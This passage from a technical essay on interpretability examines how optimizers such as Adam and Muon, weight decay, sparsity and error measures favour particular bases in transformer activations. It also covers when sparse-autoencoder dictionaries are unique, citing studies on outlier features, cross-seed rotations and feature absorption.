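Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, has a weaker effect on the choice of basis. Its standard form penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, point out that rotations and reflections preserve this sum, while general invertible maps do not. The earlier shear example changed the read map with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) into one with rows (1, 1) and (3, −4). Both maps give the same readings of their respective streams, but the squared weights add up to 15 in the first and 27 in the second.

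To see what weight decay prefers, stack all the read maps into one matrix W and put all the write maps side by side in another, V. After a change of coordinates A, the total penalty is

‖WA⁻¹‖² + ‖AV‖² = tr(W(AᵀA)⁻¹Wᵀ) + tr(Vᵀ(AᵀA)V),

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared entries and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The penalty depends on A only through AᵀA, which is the identity for every rotation and reflection. It therefore respects O(d) but not GL(d).

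Setting the derivative with respect to AᵀA to zero shows that the weight decay penalty is smallest in coordinates where WᵀW = VVᵀ, meaning that the network reads from each direction as strongly as it writes to it. Weight decay thus favours an inner product but no particular axes. Plain gradient descent is also preserved only by orthogonal changes of basis, O(d), because a general map A turns the gradient G into (A⁻¹)ᵀG, which usually differs from AG.

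For a transformer with RMSNorm, this adds no restriction on the residual stream, because normalization already limits changes of basis to rotations and reflections. It matters where the function allows any invertible change of basis, as in the value path inside an attention head or in GPT-2 without LayerNorm.

### Whether Muon removes the effect

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon, a newer optimizer. Muon keeps a running sum of gradients for each weight matrix and replaces the nonzero singular values of that sum with 1. If the sum is UΣRᵀ, where U and R hold the singular vectors, the step is proportional to URᵀ. Rotating the stream by A changes U to AU and the step to AURᵀ, so the step rotates with the stream, as it does in gradient descent. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels*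 proves, for the layers it considers, that Muon gives the same result in every orthonormal basis.

Muon should therefore create no outliers on its own, but a model trained with Muon may still have them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and between 67 and 1,575 in all but one of the versions with Muon. The outliers disappeared, with an excess kurtosis of 0.04, only in the Muon version that also had a single normalization gain and trainable matrices added after the embedding and before the unembedding.

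One reason is that developers who use Muon typically still use Adam for embeddings and biases, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). The embeddings write directly into the residual stream, so Adam can still introduce a preference for axes there. This can't be the whole explanation, because excess kurtosis was still 361 in a version that used Muon for the embeddings too. Separate normalization gains are another possible cause.

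Park and colleagues then trained their full method on a trillion tokens, and no outliers appeared. When they stored this model's weights and activations in 4 bits, its average score on ten benchmarks was 35.7, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The choice of axes matters in practice here because rounding acts on each coordinate separately.

Switching to Muon after pretraining has much less effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), fine-tuning with Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than fine-tuning with Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on the other two. There is no particular reason to expect an optimizer that treats all directions alike to remove existing outliers.

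### Axes that match across models

Kurtosis detects coordinates with unusual values. The matching test of de Varda and colleagues (November 2026), described earlier, does not depend on scale, so a coordinate doesn't score higher just because its values are large. They applied it to 12 models from six families, including Mamba, which is not a transformer.

In comparisons between models on 627 sentences, the correlation averaged 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 pairs of models. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed had a higher correlation, 0.30, but it fell by about as much after rotation.

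Correlations with human brain responses showed the same pattern, falling from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. For properties such as grammatical correctness and emotional tone, the average advantage of the native axes ranged from 0.018 to 0.054.

Axes rotated to maximize their match with the linguistic properties did far better than the stream's native axes. One rotation fitted to all the properties together scored between 0.58 and 0.78, about as high as rotations fitted to each one separately.

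The researchers also trained linear readouts to predict each property from the stream. A few coordinates carried more of the readout's weight on the native axes than after a random rotation. The researchers suggest sparse readouts like these could reduce interference between features, but they did not test this. Because they trained the readouts separately from the model, the result doesn't show that the model's later layers read from only a few coordinates.

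In Pythia models of five sizes, the advantage of the native axes was 0.003 at initialization, not statistically distinguishable from zero. It grew to 0.014 by the end of training, mostly in the later part, so most of the preference is learned. De Varda and colleagues name Adam only as a possible source. They also suggest that a stream coordinate could take on the behaviour of an MLP neuron if most of its input comes from a few neurons, since the activation function singles out neurons. Testing Adam's role would require repeating the measurements on models trained with other optimizers.

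### Do different training runs differ by a rotation?

An axis that training favours in one run may play a different role in another. Brown and colleagues found in 2023 that the neurons of separately trained image models match poorly even after reordering. They then trained new models with the early blocks copied from an earlier model and frozen, and the later blocks initialised randomly. Freezing just two blocks made the later coordinates match considerably better. A plausible reason is that the residual stream carries the early layers' coordinates forward, so later layers use the same axes.

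In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) claims that independently trained transformers compute the same function in streams that differ by a uniformly random rotation. McCann compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one model failed on the others, and at most layers its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then fitted the rotation that best mapped one model's activations onto another's for the same text. After this rotation, the SAE explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

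This is weaker evidence than it seems because it measures how well the SAE rebuilds the rotated vectors, not how close they are to the first model's vectors for the same text. In a smaller model from the same paper, an SAE explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance even in Gaussian noise with the right mean and covariance. A stricter test compared when each SAE feature was active in the two models. Rotation raised the average correlation from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. So a rotation accounts for part of the difference between runs but leaves much of it unexplained. Similarly, in the earlier comparison of two Qwen models, an unrestricted linear map fitted much better than a rotation.

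The evidence that the rotation is random is also mixed. McCann finds that its distance from the identity matrix is 31.99, almost exactly the 32 expected of a random rotation in 512 dimensions, but any reordering that leaves no coordinate in place also has a distance of 32. The paper's eigenvalue comparison has a similar weakness, because the eigenvalues of a large random reordering are also usually spread almost evenly around the unit circle. The distance to the nearest reordering is a more useful check, and it was about what chance would produce. This makes it unlikely that the models share most of their axes in a different order, but it doesn't rule out a preference as slight as the one de Varda and colleagues found.

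Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Dictionary directions from separately trained SAEs matched across seeds with an average cosine above 0.9, before any rotation. If the streams differed by a random rotation, their feature directions should differ by it too, and the best match for a typical direction would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The SAEs may have matched because they started from the same random directions and barely moved.

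The axes were much more stable within a single training run than across seeds. McCann fitted a rotation between one model's third layer at step 3,000 and the same layer at step 143,000. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.8, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between an axis and its rotated version. Across seeds, that average is close to zero.

### What a preferred axis can tell us about features

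Kaul and colleagues report that the same coordinates contain outliers whatever the input, and conclude that these coordinates are an artefact of the optimizer and do not represent a meaningful feature. This is plausible for the constant part of each value, since a constant can't distinguish one text from another. Smaller variations around that constant could still carry information.

An outlier can also be useful without representing a property of the text. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers help a model control the size of its other features. A large component makes the stream vector longer, so RMSNorm shrinks the other components. The paper reports that removing the outliers harms the model, but that adding explicit gates to do the rescaling reduces outliers without hurting performance.

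Rescaling requires a large component in some direction, but RMSNorm without a separate gain for each coordinate rescales by the same amount whichever direction that is. The usefulness of rescaling can therefore explain why a model has a large component, but not why that component lies along an axis, which the account based on Adam addresses.

The smaller preference that de Varda and colleagues found doesn't prove that the axes represent features either, since an axis can be privileged in their sense without representing a single feature. The models with independent rotations predicted text as well as the ordinary model but showed hardly any sign of special coordinates, so whatever features they used did not need their own axes.

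## How sparsity and error measures choose between equivalent dictionaries

A rule that prefers descriptions with few nonzero numbers can also single out directions, even if every reader is linear. The rule can count the features each reader uses or the features active in each text. Every change of dictionary is still algebraically possible, but some dictionaries score better than others.

### Linear readers that each use few features

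Suppose x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, and four linear readers compute 2z₁, −z₁, 3z₂ and z₁ + z₂. Rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees gives (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₂ − d₁)/√2. This changes the weights each reader puts on the features, but not the value it computes.

| Reading | Weights in the original dictionary | Weights in the rotated dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2z₁ | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| −z₁ | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
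| 3z₂ | (0, 3) | (2.12, 2.12) |
| z₁ + z₂ | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Nonzero weights | 5 | 7 |

The squared weights add up to 16 in both dictionaries, so a penalty on squares, such as weight decay, doesn't distinguish them. The original has fewer nonzero weights, so a penalty on their number favours it. That number doesn't depend on the stream's coordinates, because each weight is the product of a reading direction and a feature direction.

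Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove that counting the features each readout uses can determine a whole basis. In their setting, many prediction tasks share one representation, and each task has its own linear readout that uses only some of the features. Without a sparsity rule, any invertible mixture of the features predicts equally well once the readouts adjust. The theorem requires each learned readout to use no more features than the true readout for that task. Any representation that predicts perfectly under this rule contains the true features, up to order and scale.

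The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and three further conditions:

- The label probabilities determine the readings, and both the features and the readouts vary enough to span all m dimensions.
- For each feature, the tasks that ignore it use all the other features between them.
- Among tasks that use the same set of features, the weights vary freely, so that any fixed linear relation between them has probability zero.

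The first condition alone allows any invertible linear map, as in the theorem about next-token probabilities. The third condition is easy to overlook. The readings a + b, a + c and b + c from the earlier "and" neurons need six nonzero weights in a dictionary for a, b and c, but only three in a dictionary with one entry for each sum, so counting weights would favour the sums. But a reader that computes 2a + b would need all three sum entries and only two of the original ones. With enough readers of this kind, a, b and c give the lower count, although no reader uses any of them alone.

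Unlike Rohe and Zeng's result for varimax, this theorem allows the features to depend on one another. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, with labels computed from a few properties of each image. Their method, which penalizes readouts that use many features, recovered the properties even when they were strongly correlated. A competing method that assumes independence did much worse.

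So linear readers can privilege directions, as nonlinearities can, but not by themselves, since the theorem requires a training objective that rewards sparse readouts. A researcher could still look for the basis in which a trained model's read maps have the most zeros. This would apply Thurstone's idea of simple structure to readers instead of tests.

Superposition makes that search harder. In 768 dimensions, a reading direction can give exactly zero weight to at most 767 of 20,000 feature directions in general position. So the researcher must decide how small a weight counts as zero, which requires a scale for the features and the reading directions. The sparse readouts that de Varda and colleagues measured can't show whether trained models have this structure, because those readouts aren't part of the models.

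### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparse autoencoders apply the preference for sparsity to codes instead of readers. Whether this yields a unique code depends partly on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the standard result that if the spark is greater than 2k, no vector has two codes with at most k nonzero entries each. If a vector had two such codes, their difference would give a linear dependence among at most 2k columns.

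Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have a spark of 3, so the result covers only codes with one active feature. Codes with two active features can be ambiguous, because d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. A ReLU encoder excludes the code for −d₃, because its coefficient is negative. Directions in general position in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, which guarantees unique codes with up to 384 active features. The guarantee covers only exact equality, so very different codes could still produce almost the same vector.

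An SAE also has to find the dictionary. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) shows that the same spark condition is enough to determine it if the data contain sufficiently varied examples of every combination of k features. Any dictionary of the same size that describes the data with k active features must then match the original up to order and scale. When k = 1, this follows because each data point lies on its feature's line through the origin, so any dictionary that uses one entry at a time needs a column along each line. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data, where the dictionary and codes are unique up to an error that depends on the noise.

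It is hard for data to include every combination of features. For 4,096 features with 40 active at a time, one of Hillar and Sommer's sufficient conditions would require 41 random examples of each possible set, or about 10⁹⁸ in all. Fewer might be enough, but most sets of features never occur together in text.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) replaces this requirement with a limit on how often features occur together. For any two features, the share of the first one's occurrences that also contain the second must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. The theorem also requires that only a few features are active at once, that active features have substantial strengths, and that their directions are nearly orthogonal. Together, these conditions approximately determine the feature directions, except that another dictionary may split one feature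 into several. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three active at a time, an SAE's feature recovery rate dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6 percent.

If too many features are active, the sparsest code can be wrong even when the dictionary is right. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the three directions at 120 degrees and true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An encoder that takes dot products and applies a ReLU returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The code (0.4, 0.2, 0) reproduces the vector exactly with two active features, but it is also wrong. The paper proves that a simplified SAE, with no biases or sparsity penalty, recovers the features in the limit where almost every input has at most one active feature.

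SAEs trained on the same activations from a real model can differ substantially between runs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) repeatedly trained SAEs with 4,096 entries, 40 of them active at a time, on activations from Pythia-160M. Matched entries from two runs had directions with an average cosine of 0.81, but for a typical activation, the entries active in both runs made up only 40 percent of those active in either. Allowing negative coefficients raised these figures to 0.87 and 63 percent. A more powerful encoder made the codes almost perfectly repeatable on artificial data, but on Pythia it made them slightly less repeatable than the standard SAE's, while lowering the reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues also prove that some dictionaries allow several equally accurate encoders with different active entries, so a stable dictionary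 does not guarantee stable codes.

### How a unique dictionary can hide a general feature

The "animal" and "dog" example violates the conditions on co-occurrence. Every text about a dog is about an animal, so c, the direction for what distinguishes dogs, never occurs without a. Nelson and colleagues require that any two features sometimes appear in separate codes that share no active feature, which is also impossible for a and c because every code that contains c contains a.

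These data still have a unique sparsest dictionary. The activations lie on two lines, one along a and one along a + c, so by Hillar and Sommer's argument for k = 1, that dictionary is {a, a + c}. It has no entry for animals in general, so a dictionary can be provably unique and still leave out the feature a researcher was looking for.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, reproduced this in a small SAE with four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. The researchers then made feature 1 (present in 5 percent of inputs) occur only with feature 0 (present in 25 percent). The SAE merged feature 0 into the entry for feature 1 and turned off the entry for feature 0 whenever feature 1 was present. The merger lowers the average number of active entries for the two features from 0.30 to 0.25 per input, with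 no loss in reconstruction. Penalizing the sum of the coefficients instead of their number also favors the merger. With directions of length 1, the sum for an input that contains both features falls from 2 to √2.

They found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One entry was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", which had its own entry. The "short" entry's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a separately trained detector for initial S. But its activation was about five times as strong as the general entry's, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

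Chanin and colleagues also tested whether later layers use this component. Removing the "short" entry greatly reduced the model's preference for S when naming the word's first letter. Once they took the "starts with S" component out of the entry's direction, removing the entry no longer had a significant effect. So the later layers used the general "starts with S" direction when processing "short", even though the sparser code showed no active "starts with S" entry. They found such cases in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate them.

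### Squared error depends on how the space is stretched

If we change coordinates by a linear map A and adjust an SAE's weights to match, its code stays the same, but its squared error changes from ‖e‖² to ‖Ae‖², where e is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The two errors are equal for every e only if A is a rotation or reflection. Suppose one SAE makes an error of (1, 0) and another makes an error of (0, 3). Their squared errors are 1 and 9, so the first is better. If A stretches the first coordinate by 100, the first SAE's squared error becomes 10,000 while the second's stays at 9, so the second is better.

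This problem would disappear if SAEs reconstructed activations perfectly, because an invertible map keeps zero error at zero and doesn't change a dictionary's spark. In practice, SAE reconstructions have some error, and the error measure determines where it falls.

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, measured the effect on known features. They drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions and generated each data point from two of them. A readout then stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others. The features were random directions before the stretch in one version and after it in the other. They trained SAEs on the data before and after the stretch, matched the learned directions one to one with the true ones, and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs.

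| Space in which the features were generated | SAE trained before the stretch | SAE trained after the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stretch | 0.836 | 0.503 |
| After the stretch | 0.482 | 0.836 |

The two scores of 0.836 are equal by construction, because matching the spaces gives the SAE exactly the same training data. The drop under mismatch is the informative result, because the stretch is invertible and removes no information. The drop may be more serious than it looks, since by a rough estimate 16 random directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.45 or slightly more after the best matching.

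In a separate experiment with features generated before the stretch, the loss accounted for only part of the effect. Training on stretched data gave a score of 0.484. Correcting the loss for the stretch, while still giving the encoder stretched inputs, raised the score to 0.628. Undoing the stretch throughout raised it to 0.818. These last two versions weight errors the same way, so the remaining difference must come from how the SAE learns.

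In language models the true features are unknown, so Xiao and Wilson could compare only reconstructions. They used three models with 360 to 600 million parameters, whose unembeddings stretch some directions 14 to 79 times as much as others. They tested each model on three collections of text at two levels of sparsity, for 18 settings in total. SAEs trained without the stretch reconstructed the unstretched activations better in all 18, and SAEs trained on the logits reconstructed the logits better in 17. The largest gap was in SmolLM2, the model with the most uneven unembedding, where removing the stretch raised the explained variance in unstretched coordinates from 54 to 64 percent in one setting.

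Neither result identifies the better features, because each kind of SAE did best on roughly the measure it was trained to improve. When used one at a time to detect a text's emotion, topic or sentiment, singular directions of the unembedding worked better than SAE features in all 18 settings. Training time also matters. On a small readout with six outputs, which stretches directions by a ratio of only 1.4, longer training reduced an advantage in explained variance from 0.020 to 0.002.

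The comparison also included SAEs trained on the ordinary final activations. For these models, the unstretched coordinates are a rotation of those activations, so SAEs trained on either have the same loss in theory. Their average explained variance differed by at most 0.012, far less than the largest gap caused by stretching. Adam's dependence on the axes could explain the small difference, although the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

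One reason to measure errors by their ordinary length is that a transformer's normalization restricts changes of coordinates to rotations, which preserve length. But errors of the same length don't all affect later layers equally. If J is the Jacobian of a later quantity, ‖Je‖² better measures how much a small error e affects it. The two measures can favour different dictionaries, and which to use depends on whether the dictionary should describe the activations or what later layers do with them.

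### Noise as a tie-breaker

Networks that compute the same function can differ in how well they tolerate noise, which could lead training to favor one representation over another. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes this for linear networks that compute W₂W₁x, where W₂ can undo any invertible change to the hidden layer. Noise in the input doesn't favor any of these equivalent networks, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁.

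Noise in the weights distinguishes between networks that compute the same function. If each weight varies independently, the expected loss rises with the size of the hidden activations, which multiply the noise in W₂, and with the size of W₂, which multiplies the noise in W₁. Suppose a single hidden unit stores qx and the readout multiplies it by 1/q, so that the output is x for any nonzero q. With suitable scaling, noise adds q² + 1/q² to the expected loss, which is 2 for q = 1 and about 100 for q = 10.

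Braun and colleagues prove that the networks most robust to weight noise have the same hidden representation up to a rotation or reflection. Like weight decay, this kind of noise selects an inner product but not the axes. Noise that affects each coordinate separately, such as 4-bit rounding error, can also select the axes.

The result may extend partly to nonlinear networks. In a ReLU network trained to recognize handwritten digits, adding unused neurons, duplicating neurons or rescaling them didn't change the function the network computed but made the network more sensitive to weight noise. Braun and colleagues also reshaped the network's hidden activations on 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. They describe robustness as a bias that training may or may not have, so a network may not use the most robust representation.

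### The researcher's preferences and the model's

One can object that sparsity and squared error reflect what the researcher wants from a description, and are evidence about the model only if its training favoured the same things. This is largely right for squared error, since a language model's training objective contains no SAE reconstruction error, and Xiao and Wilson call their coordinates one choice of how to measure distances.

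The objection is weaker for sparse data. If activations lie along a few lines, they do so in every coordinate system, whatever the researcher prefers. But this is a property of the activations' statistics, and later layers can use a direction that the sparsest description hides, as the word "short" shows. To claim that the model's computation favours the sparse dictionary, a researcher needs separate evidence from how later layers respond or from a pressure in training.

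Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, analyse a case in which the network itself is under such pressure. With enough dimensions, a classifier with a linear readout and a softmax determines the underlying variables only up to a linear map. They then require the activations to be non-negative, hold their variance fixed within each class, and favour small activations. Under these conditions, if there are exactly as many neurons as variables, each neuron must represent one variable.

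Two independent variables, each with an exponential distribution of mean 1, show why. A neuron that represents one of them has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so its average squared activation is 2. A neuron that represents their sum divided by √2 has the same variance but a mean of 1.41, so its average squared activation is 3. Subtracting one variable from the other would lower the mean but make some activations negative.

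In simulations with sparse, non-negative variables, networks with a ReLU on the representation gradually aligned their neurons with the variables, while networks without it kept the variables mixed. This argument doesn't apply to the axes of the residual stream, which can take negative values. It is more relevant to MLP neurons, but the theorem requires equal numbers of features and neurons, so it would not cover a language model with more features than neurons.
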